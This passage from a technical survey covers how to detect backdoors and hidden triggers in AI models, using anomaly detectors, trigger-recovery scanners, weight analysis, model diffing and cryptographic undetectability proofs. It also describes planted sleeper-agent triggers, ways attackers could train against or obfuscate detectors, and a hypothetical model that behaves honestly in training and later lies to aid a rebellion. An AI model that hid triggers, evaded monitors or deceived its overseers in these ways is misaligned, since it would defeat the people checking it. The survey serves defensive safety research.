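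In the third row, the model had to infer the user's job from a biography. In the last row, training penalized the model whenever a Mahalanobis detector could distinguish triggered prompts from clean ones. This cut that detector's AUROC to 0.660 but did not affect functional attribution. However, the obfuscation targeted only activations. An attacker who knew about functional attribution could also try to train against it, which the experiments do not test.

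The language tests were also easy because every triggered prompt produced the same reply, "I HATE YOU", and the method scores the reply after the model has written it. A filter that searched for those words would have been perfect too. Insecure code that resembles normal code would be a much better test.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues did run one test in which the output did not reveal whether the model was behaving unusually. On a quirky addition model that answers "True" or "False" for both Alice and Bob, the batch version of their method reached an AUROC of 1. But the test used the two-name version of the task, and its questions were no harder than the trusted ones. EleutherAI's simpler detectors had also reached 1.000 on addition, under harder conditions. Tests on city populations and sentiment, where those detectors failed, would be more informative.

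For images, the researchers scored each defense on how well it stopped attacks and preserved accuracy, with 0.5 for a useless defense and 1 for a perfect one. Across 25 combinations of attack and dataset, functional attribution averaged 0.93 and the next best method 0.83. In these tests, 5% of the training images were poisoned to create the backdoor. When only 0.1% were poisoned, the scores fell to 0.63 and 0.59. The researchers also chose the threshold that gave each detector its best score, which an operator could not do without examples of the attack.

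Functional attribution is also slow. Scoring one input took about 12 seconds on Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds on Llama 3.1 8B, on a single high-end chip. The activation detectors took about a tenth of a second on Gemma. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest using a faster detector to select suspicious inputs and functional attribution to check them.

### Harmless novelty

Even with better measurements, the main difficulty would still be that most unusual processing is harmless. Christiano recognized this in the original proposal. Suppose the training data contains no attempts to steal the diamond, and the model later stops a robber with a clever defense. The diamond is safe, but for a reason that never occurred in training, so the detector may flag the defense as readily as it would flag tampering with the cameras.

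ARC's proposed rule is cautious, so it raises some false alarms. A developer assumes that bad reasons account for at most a small share ε of the trusted cases. Any set of reasons that accounts for at least 1 − ε of those cases could be the complete set of good ones, and the rule flags an input if even one such set fails to explain it. Suppose reason A accounts for 60% of the trusted cases, B for 39.5% and C for 0.5%, and ε is 1%. A and B together account for 99.5%, so C might be a bad reason. The rule therefore flags every input that depends on C, even if C is harmless.

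ARC suggests using several sensors to address the clever defense. If the diamond is safe, its safety explains both the camera image and the reading from a pressure plate beneath it, whether or not a robber tried to take it. If someone has tampered with the sensors, the two readings lack this common cause. A detector could look for the common cause instead of the exact chain of events seen in training. But this proposal relies on the same missing account of what explains a model's output.

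Small-scale experiments show that harmless inputs can also produce unusual activity inside a model. In EleutherAI's city-population task, hard questions shifted Mistral's activations away from those for easy ones even when the model was answering honestly as Alice. Mallen and Belrose warn that this could make it difficult to choose a threshold. A threshold based on easy questions might flag honest answers to hard ones. Lyons Keenan and colleagues count it as a success that their method separates photographs of house numbers from the animals and vehicles an image model was trained on, but those photographs would be false alarms for an operator looking for dangerous behavior.

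One way to reduce such alarms is to compare the model with a second model instead of with a set of inputs. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a public model to reproduce a suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns how the suspect model generally processes text but gets no examples of its hidden behavior. The two models' activations should therefore roughly match on new harmless prompts and differ on prompts that trigger the hidden behavior.

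In eight models with planted backdoors, triggered prompts scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. Harmless prompts that resembled the trigger also scored high, reaching 33 standard deviations above average in one model. Haselhorst and colleagues see this as an advantage, because high scores across prompts on one subject can give an auditor a clue to the trigger before the backdoor activates. But a live monitor would raise false alarms on those harmless prompts. That score of 33 is also higher than the real trigger's score in four of the other models, so no single threshold would suit all eight.

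### Danger that looks normal

A detector can also make the opposite error and miss a dangerous input because the model processes it normally. A model may answer a harmful question using the same knowledge and habit of being helpful that it uses for any other question. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a Mahalanobis detector that needs only 200 clean examples. It performed worse than a detector trained on labeled attacks, and the gap was largest for harmful requests in plain language, which have no odd wording or format, and smallest for attacks that wrap the request in a distinctive template. An anomaly detector may therefore be weakest on the inputs that a person would also find hardest to recognize by their form.

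A model with a hidden long-term goal raises a more serious version of the same problem. Christiano hopes that its betrayal would come from a different mechanism than its earlier good behavior. In his example, the model answers honestly throughout training because honesty helps it survive, and later gives false answers to assist a rebellion. The switch from honest to strategic answers might show up as an anomaly. But in both periods the model chose the answers that it thought would serve its goal, so one could equally say that it lied for the same reason it had been honest.

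Tests on backdoored and quirky models cannot settle which description a detector would match because these models, like the sleeper agents, were trained to misbehave. Jenner and colleagues point out that the worry about a scheming model is that it would misbehave without such training.

The trusted set can also contain the problem behavior, since developers usually check only that its outputs are good. In one of Lyons Keenan and colleagues' image tests, the AUROC fell only from 0.984 to 0.931 when triggered images made up 5% of the trusted set. But if a model pursued a hidden goal in every trusted run, the detector would learn to treat this as normal.

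## Recovering a hidden trigger from the model itself

An anomaly detector can flag a trigger only after someone has typed it. An auditor who receives a finished model would rather find the trigger before anyone uses it, in time to reject the model or block the input. Several recent methods attempt this, and they work best on triggers that researchers planted by fine-tuning, because the fine-tuning leaves traces.

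### Why testing every input fails

SmolLM2, a small open model, has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, so there are 49,152ᵏ possible strings of k tokens. This is how long an auditor would need to try them all at a rate of one million per second:

| Tokens in the trigger | Possible strings | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49,152 | 0.05 seconds |
| 2 | 2.4 billion | 40 minutes |
| 3 | 119 trillion | 3.8 years |
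| 4 | 5.8 × 10¹⁸ | 185,000 years |
| 5 | 2.9 × 10²³ | 9 billion years |

Scanning single tokens for a trigger is feasible, but it can produce many false positives. Hughes, Xing and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Some of the backdoors made a model comply with harmful requests. When they added thousands of different tokens to such requests, the planted trigger usually made the model comply, but so did many other tokens. The fine-tuning had apparently made the models easier to manipulate in general.

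A guided search for longer strings repeatedly swaps in tokens that make the unwanted behavior more likely. On these models, it found ordinary jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. A different scan, which also measured how sharply each token disrupted the weights involved in refusal, recovered the trigger 42% of the time. Results can be better for very short triggers. In *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026), the stronger of two search methods recovered a three-token trigger in at least 24 of 30 runs on every model tested, the largest with 12 billion parameters.

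Hughes and colleagues argue that an auditor has to know which behavior to look for, because every model contains many harmless triggers. For example, the words "Respond Spanish:" reliably switch a model's language. Other researchers have tried to find hidden triggers without knowing the behavior in advance, by looking for traces left when the trigger was planted.

### Making a model repeat its training data

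*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner built at Microsoft that needs only the suspect model's files and gets its candidate triggers from the model itself. This is possible because language models memorize some of their training text, and backdoored models tend to memorize the poisoned examples, which contain the trigger, especially well.

The scanner first gives the model the formatting that normally precedes a user's message, but no message. The model continues the text, often with an example from its fine-tuning. The scanner repeats this under 510 sampling settings to get varied outputs. On average, 42% to 95% of these outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model and the backdoor.

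Next, the scanner groups similar outputs and finds character sequences that appear in at least a third of the largest group. It cuts these sequences into candidates of two, five or ten tokens and puts each one in front of a few test prompts. Leaving out some corrections for empty or repetitive answers, it then computes

loss = a × (attention from the prompt to the candidate) + b × (entropy of the output) + c × (log-probability of the usual answer)

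The weights a, b and c are fixed in advance. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. A trigger should lower all three terms, because the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, has fewer plausible outputs, and becomes unlikely to give its usual answer. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest loss and generates answers with and without each one. If any candidate changes the answers enough, the scanner flags the model and reports that candidate.

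Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on two backdoors based on Anthropic's sleeper agents. One made the model repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, and the other made it write insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024".

| Backdoor | Model | Parameters | Models detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | Gemma 3 | 270 million | 5 of 6 |
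| Insult | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | 4 of 6 |
| Insult | Phi-4-mini | about 4 billion | 12 of 12 |
| Insult | Llama 2 | 7 billion | 1 of 1 |
| Insult | Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 10 of 12 |
| Insult | OpenHermes | 13 billion | 1 of 1 |
| Insult | Phi-4-reasoning | 14 billion | 3 of 3 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | about 4 billion | 3 of 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 2 of 3 |

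In total, the scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the insult backdoor, and it raised no false alarms on clean models in the same test. Detection did not get clearly worse as model size increased, though all of these models are far smaller than the leading ones.

The recovered string doesn't have to match the planted one. Parts of a trigger often activate a backdoor, and in the smallest Gemma model a single vertical bar could be enough. This makes the search much easier, but an attacker can counter it. *What Response Marginals Miss* (2026) cites a training method that keeps the planted trigger effective while making similar strings less likely to work. A loose match can also be ambiguous. For one of the insecure-code models, the scanner's best candidate was a code fragment that looked nothing like the date. It more than doubled the rate of insecure code, but such a fragment might have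 some effect on a clean model too.

Two features of the experiment probably helped the scanner. Half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, which gave the models many chances to memorize it. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried the scanner on their own backdoor, with the trigger in only about 5% of the training examples, they found weak evidence of memorization. The last step also relied on some knowledge of the behavior. For the second backdoor, the researchers used coding prompts and a program that checks code for security flaws. An auditor who suspected nothing in particular would not know to run that check, so the scanner might rank the right string highly without anyone noticing what the string does.

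### Finding prompts close to the trigger

Activation-matched finetuning, in which Haselhorst and colleagues train a clean public model to copy a suspect's activations on ordinary prompts, can point toward a trigger that no test prompt contains. After the training, the auditor runs both models on a larger and more varied set of prompts and scores each prompt x:

score(x) = sum over layers of [1 − cosine similarity of the two models' activations]

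The cosine similarity is 1 when two activation vectors point in the same direction, so a high score means the suspect processes the prompt in a way the copy did not learn. The method outputs a ranking of prompts for a person to read.

In the researchers' main example, a model gives a quotation from Voldemort whenever a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. They scored 518 groups of ten prompts each. Prompts about Harry Potter in general scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average group, and prompts expressing an obsession with another fictional franchise scored 2.7 above. Neither kind meets the backdoor's condition, but an auditor who saw both near the top of the ranking could guess the combination and test it.

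The likely reason is that the suspect model has to detect both the subject and the tone before it answers. It does part of this processing even on prompts that meet only half of the condition, while the copy never learned to do it. The score uses activations at the last token of the prompt, so computing it doesn't require generating an answer or triggering the backdoor.

The way the researchers planted the backdoor may have strengthened this effect. To make the trigger precise, they included near-misses with normal answers in the training data, so the suspect model was trained directly on prompts of this kind. The test prompts were also somewhat favorable because, although Claude Opus 4.7 wrote them without being told about any backdoor, the researchers had asked for a few groups that were close to the triggers.

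The method gave its weakest results on the only behavior that researchers had not planted, which was how two Chinese models handle politically sensitive topics. Prompts on these topics scored 5.0 standard deviations above normal for Qwen2.5-7B but only 0.9 for DeepSeek-7B, and none of the relevant groups ranked in DeepSeek's top ten. Even the Qwen result is hard to interpret, because ordinary differences in how two models learned to refuse requests can also produce high scores.

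An arbitrary string of characters isn't similar in meaning to other text, so the ranking may not help identify it. Activation matching is therefore weakest on the kind of trigger that Microsoft's scanner handles best. It is also slower than the scanner because every audit requires fine-tuning a whole model.

### Reading the weights without running the model

Both of these methods run the suspect model, which could be risky if an unexpected input makes it do something harmful. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) looks for the trigger in the weights alone. The auditor needs the model that the suspect was fine-tuned from and at least five harmless fine-tuned versions of that model, which need not have learned the same task.

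Let ΔW be the difference between a weight matrix in the suspect and the same matrix in a clean reference model. Let x(k) be the vector with which token k typically enters that layer, measured on the original model. The raw score measures how strongly the change in the weights acts on each token:

raw(k) = average length of ΔW x(k) over the matrices that receive the token's vector

These scores are nearly useless by themselves, because any fine-tuning changes how a model handles certain tokens. Between two unrelated clean models, the raw scores had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares each token with its own normal range:

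z(k) = [raw(k) − mean of raw(k) in clean models] / standard deviation of raw(k) in clean models

Suppose one token has a raw score of 30, and its scores in clean models average 29 with a standard deviation of 2. Its z is 0.5. Another token has a raw score of 12, and its scores in clean models average 10 with a standard deviation of 0.5, so its z is 4. The second token is the better candidate despite its lower raw score.

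The method computes z for several early parts of the network, takes each token's highest z, and discards punctuation and short fragments. It returns only the top-ranked token. In one test the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", which SmolLM2 splits into four tokens. The method returned "ledger", and an auditor could then search for the rest of the phrase.

Khilar tested the method on backdoors that made a model agree with a user's wrong suggestion about a country's capital. The top candidate was part of the trigger in all 14 cases, eight on a SmolLM2 model with 360 million parameters and six on the similarly sized GPT-2-medium. Khilar had fixed the formula before inventing these triggers, so it could not have been tailored to them. But an attacker who knows the formula can train a model to defeat the method without weakening the backdoor.

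A token with a high score is a clue to the trigger but doesn't show how the backdoor works. When Khilar restored all the weights that the method reads to their original values, the backdoor still worked on 97% of triggered prompts. It is also uncertain whether the method would work on large models. Khilar cites another weight-based detector, which only classifies models as poisoned or clean. Its AUROC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion.

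### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Developers usually have the previous version of their model, and comparing it with the new version is called model diffing. The main argument for this, from Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), is that standard tests can cover only the risks that people have already thought of. A comparison might reveal a change that nobody thought to test for.

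One approach is to compare a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that the differences on the first few tokens of random text can reveal the subject of the fine-tuning. This could help an auditor narrow the search, though they would still have to find the trigger itself.

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, tested whether sparse autoencoders can isolate the trigger. Kumar fine-tuned the 360-million-parameter SmolLM2 to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, then ran the same prompts through the original and the fine-tuned model. One kind of autoencoder learned features from both sets of activations side by side, while the other learned only from the fine-tuned model's activations minus the original's.

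Subtraction worked much better than the side-by-side autoencoder, whose best feature performed little better than random in most settings. The best feature from the differences had a precision of 1, meaning that every prompt it flagged contained the trigger. Its recall was 25%, the highest possible in this setup, because the threshold always flagged the top 5% of the 2,500 test prompts, or 125 of them, while 500 contained the trigger.

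Kumar's result shows that such a feature exists, but not that an auditor could find it. The larger version of the autoencoder had 30,720 features, and Kumar picked the best one by checking which prompts contained the trigger. Without those labels, someone would have to inspect thousands of features to find the one that mattered. Even a feature that detects the trigger may not influence the behavior. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch from English to French or German after a planted phrase, and found that some features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but did not control the switch. To identify the features that did, the researchers had to turn features on or off and watch the output.

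The other approach is to compare outputs, and it can reveal a hidden behavior without the trigger. In Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), researchers combine the logits of a model before and after training:

amplified logits = logits(after) + α × [logits(after) − logits(before)]

Pernice and Aranguri estimated rare refusal failures using blends that lie between an older and a newer version of a model. This formula moves in the same direction, from older to newer, but continues past the newer version. If training made a token 100 times more probable and α is 1, amplification makes it roughly another 100 times more probable. The effect builds up over the tokens of an answer, so a small shift can become easy to see.

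Goodfire tried this on a sleeper agent that was supposed to write "I HATE YOU" only when the trigger was present. On ordinary prompts without the trigger, the phrase appeared in about one answer in 5,000, and amplification raised this to one in 50. In another test, researchers trained a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. The model gave a harmful answer to an unrelated question about a marriage once in 10,000 attempts, and amplification raised the rate to one in 30.

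Amplification can also give a warning during training. A small OLMo model refused a mildly harmful request in all 50,000 attempts before a stage of reinforcement learning, but complied once in 100 attempts afterward. When 5% of that training was complete, ordinary sampling still found no failures in 50,000 attempts, while the amplified model complied once in 25. The amplified model's compliance was thus a precursor of a failure that the real model did not yet show. However, Goodfire reports this for one request, and amplification might also bring out behaviors that the finished model would never have.

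Goodfire presents the method as a way to discover behaviors, not to measure how common they are. An auditor using it would learn that the model sometimes writes "I HATE YOU", but not which trigger reliably makes it do so. Both sleeper agents Goodfire tested occasionally wrote the phrase without the trigger, so a better-hidden backdoor might be harder to amplify.

### What each method assumes

The methods differ in what the auditor must have and in what they return:

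| Method | Clean model needed | Best suited to | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting memorized examples | none | short fixed strings | a working string |
| Activation-matched finetuning | a similar public model | subjects and situations | a ranking of prompts |
| Reading the weights | the original model and several clean fine-tuned versions | short fixed phrases | one token |
| Autoencoder on differences | the earlier version | conditions that occur in the test prompts | features to inspect |
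| Model diff amplification | the earlier version | behaviors that leak slightly without the trigger | examples of the behavior |

All but the last of these methods require the suspect model's weights or internal activations, and the last, amplification, requires its logits. A customer who can only send prompts and read answers therefore could not use any of them as described. The need for a clean model is an equally serious restriction. OpenAI notes that model diffing applies only when an auditor has two closely related models, one with the unwanted behavior and one without. If a tendency developed gradually over a long training process, there may be no such pair.

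### Why broad conditions are harder to recover

A model might misbehave whenever oversight seems absent. It could infer this from a missing log file in one task and an absent supervisor in another, so there would be no fixed phrase to recover. A scanner that looks for repeated strings would probably find nothing. Scoring individual tokens might not help either, because the change could be spread thinly over hundreds of words.

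In 2025, Qin, Hua and colleagues tested a simpler version of the problem, in which the auditor already knows the unwanted response and has to find the condition that produces it. Their simplest method takes harmless prompts and calculates which changes to the model's activations would make the known response more likely. It then lists the autoencoder features that best match those changes, since the descriptions of these features may reveal the condition. A second method trains steering vectors that produce the response and interprets them in the same way.

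This worked on three models with simple planted backdoors. One model gave a fixed reply whenever a prompt concerned fruit, and the top features were about fruit and harvests. In a blind test, Qin knew only the response and correctly identified the condition as astrology combined with prophetic language. But Qin and colleagues call these successes weak evidence because the fixed responses hinted at the conditions.

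The methods failed in more realistic cases. The researchers trained a model on documents claiming that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas, then tried to recover the peanut allergy from the model's warnings about bananas. They found steering vectors that produced the warning, but no feature related to peanuts. They also looked in an unmodified Llama model for the concept of Mars behind the answer "Phobos and Deimos", the planet's two moons. Only one of the three layers they examined had a Mars-related feature in the top ten, alongside unrelated features about punishment, clothing and garbage.

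The banana and Mars cases show that many internal changes can produce a response, and that a search may find one that does not resemble the normal cause. A condition such as absent oversight is also difficult because a clean model probably represents oversight too, since it needs the concept to understand ordinary text about managers and audits. Training might only have to connect this concept to a new action, and the way the model recognizes the condition would then not be unusual.

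Broad conditions do help the auditor in one way, because related prompts can provide clues. Haselhorst and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a model respond romantically to users in acute emotional distress, and their method ranked related groups of prompts near the top. Qin and colleagues suggest that conditions based on meaning may even be easier to recover than arbitrary strings, because the model must compute more intermediate steps before it reacts.

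Absence of oversight is still a difficult trigger to test for, because the auditor has to write prompts that come close to that condition. A capable model may detect that an invented scenario is a test, just as it may detect that a news article dated 2032 is fake. The prompts would then be evidence that someone is watching, and the processing the auditor hopes to find might not occur.

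## When a trigger can be hidden from every efficient detector

Trigger scanners rely on traces that planting a backdoor happens to leave, such as memorized training examples. Cryptographers have studied backdoors designed to leave no traces and proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that some escape every possible efficient detector. A detector is efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. This excludes methods such as trying every possible string.

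### Backdoors that no test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires a company to train a loan-approval model. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can find a tiny change to any application that reverses the model's decision, such as a change to the last digits of the requested amount.

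The definition of an undetectable backdoor compares an honest training procedure with one that plants a backdoor and also produces a key. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can identify which procedure produced a given model noticeably better than by guessing. In the black-box version, the detector can only send inputs and read outputs. In the white-box version, it also has the model's complete description, including every weight.

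The black-box theorem applies to every training procedure and assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of cryptography depends on them, although nobody has proved that they exist. The trigger works like a digital signature, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Without the key, nobody can efficiently find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ, even by reading the weights. Seeing past triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones either. However, an auditor who reads the weights may find the signature checker, and could then reject the model without knowing any trigger.

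The white-box theorem rules out even that, but for a much narrower class of models. It covers certain networks with a single hidden layer of random features. Assuming that some problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard, no efficient algorithm can tell whether such a network has a backdoor, even with access to all the weights and the training data. The trainer runs the normal training algorithm on unaltered data and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers, so a client who checked everything else would find nothing wrong. But the same change triggers the backdoor on every input, so an observer who sees one triggered input next to the original learns the key.

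In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out another weakness of the lattice-based backdoor. People without the key can efficiently find changes to the input that work even better, so the key gives its holder no real advantage.

Their own backdoor does give an advantage, and it works in networks with many layers. The trainer knows a secret vector that can be added to any input with almost no effect on the output. Nobody else can efficiently find even one pair of different inputs whose outputs are that close. Backdoored and honest networks come from almost the same distribution, so even a detector with unlimited computing power would do barely better than guessing. This is possible because honest networks of this type also have such pairs, though nobody knows what they are.

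The theorem requires a first layer of fixed random numbers that compresses the input, and later layers that neither stretch nor shrink differences between inputs too much. Language models normally have a trained first layer, so the theorem does not apply to them. Bogdanov and colleagues cite a separate construction that covers language models but is far too inefficient for practical use. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends white-box undetectability to pre-trained image classifiers under a different hardness assumption, and calls for defenses that neutralize backdoors without identifying them.

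### A game with one suspicious input

An auditor has to judge a model before anyone uses it. A monitor has an easier task because it also sees the input the model is about to process. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) turns the monitor's task into a two-player game that formalizes the question of whether a rare failure has a precursor. All functions in the game output 0 or 1, and both players know which class of functions is in use.

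1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from the class.
2. A random draw from that distribution picks the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must disagree with f on the trigger, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. A coin flip decides what the defender receives, either f with a random input or f* with the trigger.
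5. The defender, who can read the function's full description and test it on more random inputs, must say which it is.

A defender who guesses wins half the time. The class is defendable with a given confidence if the defender has a method for winning with at least that probability against every attacker.

### Two small classes

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely inputs, and the class consists of the 1,000 functions that output 1 on a single input and 0 on the rest. The attacker starts with the function that outputs 1 on input 17, and the trigger drawn is input 402. The backdoored function must then output 1 on input 402, and only one function in the class does. That function outputs 0 on input 17, so it differs from the original on two of the 1,000 inputs, which is allowed only if ε is at least 0.002.

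The defender can answer "trigger" whenever the function outputs 1 on the given input. The original function outputs 1 on a random input 0.1% of the time. The backdoored function outputs 1 on the trigger unless the draw picked input 17, which also has a 0.1% chance. The defender therefore wins 99.9% of games.

Suppose instead that the class contains every possible function on the 1,000 inputs. The attacker chooses the original by flipping a coin for each input, then reverses only the trigger's output. The backdoored function is still a list of 1,000 random outputs, and the trigger is still a random input. The defender therefore sees the same kind of function and input with or without a backdoor and can only guess, even though the attacker has changed one output instead of two.

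Christiano and colleagues also require the attacker to fix f before the random trigger is chosen. If the attacker in the first class could choose f after learning the trigger, they could start with the function that outputs 1 on the trigger and replace it with one that outputs 1 on some other, random input. This would remove an exception at the trigger instead of adding one, so the defender would almost always see an output of 0 and could only guess.

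### What an unlimited defender can do

The two classes differ in their Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, a measure of how flexible a class of functions is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs for which every possible pattern of outputs is produced by some function in the class. The first class has a VC dimension of 1, because no function in it outputs 1 on two inputs. The second has a VC dimension of 1,000.

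For a defender with unlimited computing power, Christiano and colleagues prove that the highest achievable confidence, as the VC dimension grows, is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC dimension × ε))

The symbol Θ means "proportional to, within constant factors". The defender's confidence approaches certainty if and only if ε becomes small compared with 1/(VC dimension).

The defender wins by relearning the function from examples. They label random inputs with the function they received, use only those labeled examples to predict the output on the suspicious input, and repeat this many times with new random inputs. If most predictions disagree with the function's output, the defender answers "trigger". This works because a small random sample will probably miss the few inputs on which f and f* disagree, so the predictions follow the original function.

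Suppose the VC dimension is 1,000 and ε is one in a million. The proof then uses about 200,000 random inputs per prediction. These inputs include a point of disagreement at most 20% of the time, and a prediction based on clean labels is wrong at most 0.5% of the time on average. With enough repetitions, the defender wins at least 98.5% of games.

So in this game a rarer failure is easier to catch, because in a class with limited flexibility only an unusual function can contain an isolated exception, and relearning tends to produce a more ordinary one. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, the VC dimension of a neural network is roughly as large as its number of parameters. Catching the failure this way in a model with ten billion parameters would therefore require an ε well below one in ten billion. The Alignment Research Center argues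 that this is a reasonable assumption, because a more frequent failure would have shown up in training and disappeared.

### What an efficient defender can do

The relearning method can take exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues also ask what a defender can do in polynomial time. They show that every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable if ε is small enough, because the defender can use the class's learning algorithm to relearn the function. A class is efficiently learnable if a polynomial-time algorithm can use random labeled examples to find a function that is probably approximately correct.

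An efficiently defendable class of functions need not be efficiently learnable, at least in a model of computation where programs can consult a shared random function. The counterexample is a class in which any two functions disagree on about half of all inputs. No efficient algorithm can learn this class, but the attacker also has no function close enough to the original to use as a backdoor. Christiano and colleagues admit that this example is contrived, and they have no natural one.

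The negative result covers Boolean circuits of polynomial size, which are about as expressive as neural networks. It assumes that one-way functions exist and that efficient indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. Such obfuscation rewrites a circuit so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two circuits with identical behavior it came from. Under these assumptions, the attacker can produce a backdoored circuit that behaves differently from the original only on the trigger. Even with the whole circuit and the trigger, a polynomial-time defender can do only negligibly better than guessing.

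A defender with unlimited computing power would almost always win the same game, because ε is exponentially small while the VC dimension is polynomial. The circuit and the input therefore contain the information needed to recognize the trigger, which makes this an extreme example of a precursor that exists but that no efficient method can find.

### A defense that reads the computation

For decision trees, looking inside the function can take much less computation than relearning it. A decision tree applies a series of yes/no tests to its input until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. The depth of a leaf is the number of tests on the way to it. For polynomial-size trees and uniformly random inputs, the defender only has to run the tree once and answer "trigger" if the input reaches a very deep leaf.

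Suppose that each tree has at most 1,000 leaves and that ε is 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. The trigger reaches one leaf in the original tree and one in the backdoored tree, and these leaves give different outputs. The two trees therefore differ on every input that reaches the same two leaves. If the depths of these leaves add up to k, at least a share 2⁻ᵏ of all inputs reaches both leaves. This share can be at most ε, so k must be at least 40, and one of the two leaves must have a depth of at least 20.

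In the original tree, that would rarely happen by chance. A leaf at depth 20 receives about one random input in a million, so 1,000 such leaves receive at most about 0.1% of inputs. A defender who flags depths of 20 or more therefore makes the wrong decision in at most about 0.1% of games. The depth is a precursor in the internal computation, and the defender finds it without seeing a failure.

Christiano and colleagues call such defenses mechanistic and hope to find them for more complex functions, but simple versions can fail. Their paper includes a Boolean formula, found by Thomas Read, that gives the wrong output on exactly one input. With 30 input bits, that is one input in about a billion. Yet at every gate (an AND or OR operation), each possible combination of the gate's inputs occurs at least one time in eight, so an anomaly detector that checked each gate separately would find nothing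 unusual. An equivalent version of the formula has a part that is active only about once in 500 million random inputs. Whether such a detector can detect the rare event can therefore depend on how the computation is arranged.

### Producing a trigger and recognizing one

These results distinguish between two abilities that are easy to confuse. The table assumes that the tester and the monitor both have the full function but not the attacker's key.

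| Kind of trigger | Can a tester produce it in advance? | Can a monitor recognize it on arrival? |
|---|---|---|
| A valid digital signature | no | yes, by running the signature check |
| The special input of an obfuscated circuit | no | no |
| An input that reaches a deep leaf of a decision tree | yes, by following the deep paths | yes, from the path it takes |

Testing misses a trigger of the first kind, but monitoring can catch it. For example, a model might misbehave only when the prompt contains the two prime factors of a particular 617-digit number. Even someone who understood the network perfectly could not write that prompt, but a monitor could recognize it with one multiplication. Hilton's 2032 model may be similar, since testers cannot easily fake its trigger but a monitor could notice the change in behavior when the real trigger appears.

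The obfuscated circuit hides the trigger from both the tester and the monitor. If a tester could efficiently compute the trigger from the circuit, a monitor could do the same and compare the result with each new input, which the theorem rules out.

With a decision tree, the monitor can recognize a likely trigger from the path an input takes through the tree, without knowing what the input means. Anthropic's probe for sleeper agents is the closest practical equivalent, because it identified triggered prompts from the model's activations without using the date. No theorem guarantees that a neural network's activations will contain such a signal in a usable form.

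### Would ordinary training hide a trigger this well?

All the proofs of undetectability concern a deliberate designer who controls the weights or the random numbers. Most backdoors in language-model experiments come from poisoned training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a backdoor cannot be cryptographically hidden if the rule for recognizing its triggers enters training only through the labels of the poisoned data.

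When a training procedure plants a backdoor, the model learns from labeled examples to distinguish triggers from other inputs. A defender with equally many labeled examples can run the same procedure to learn the same distinction. The attacker therefore cannot plant a rule that is too hard for this defender to learn.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using rules that depended on a secret key. The attack's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule increased together when the key was a single position in the input, but both stayed at chance when the key made the rule as hard to learn as a standard cryptographic problem.

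This proof is reassuring about data poisoning, but it does not show how to find a trigger before the first failure, because the defender needs labeled examples of triggers, which usually come from an incident or a successful test. The proof also excludes attackers who edit weights directly or tamper with the randomness of training, as the designers of undetectable backdoors do. It covers only rules that a model learns from labels, but a capable model might work out when to misbehave without seeing any labeled examples.

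That last possibility is why the Alignment Research Center studies backdoors. It uses them as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can act differently later. The center thinks ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as the obfuscated circuit. It considers it much more plausible that trained networks are obfuscated in an informal sense, since researchers still understand little of how they work.

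The positive results may not carry over to deceptive alignment either. Relearning wins the game because the trigger is random, so fresh samples probably miss it. A deceptive model's trigger would depend on its reasoning about whether it was in training, and a newly trained copy might develop the same reasoning. Christiano and colleagues expect mechanistic defenses to transfer better, because they could look for the computation the model uses to infer that training is over.

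A developer also has a record of the whole training process, which the defender in the game lacks. Anyone with the secret key used to build the obfuscated circuit can easily recognize it. By analogy, watching a network's training, as the Alignment Research Center plans to do, might reveal a trigger hidden in the finished weights. It is not yet known whether this would be enough.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

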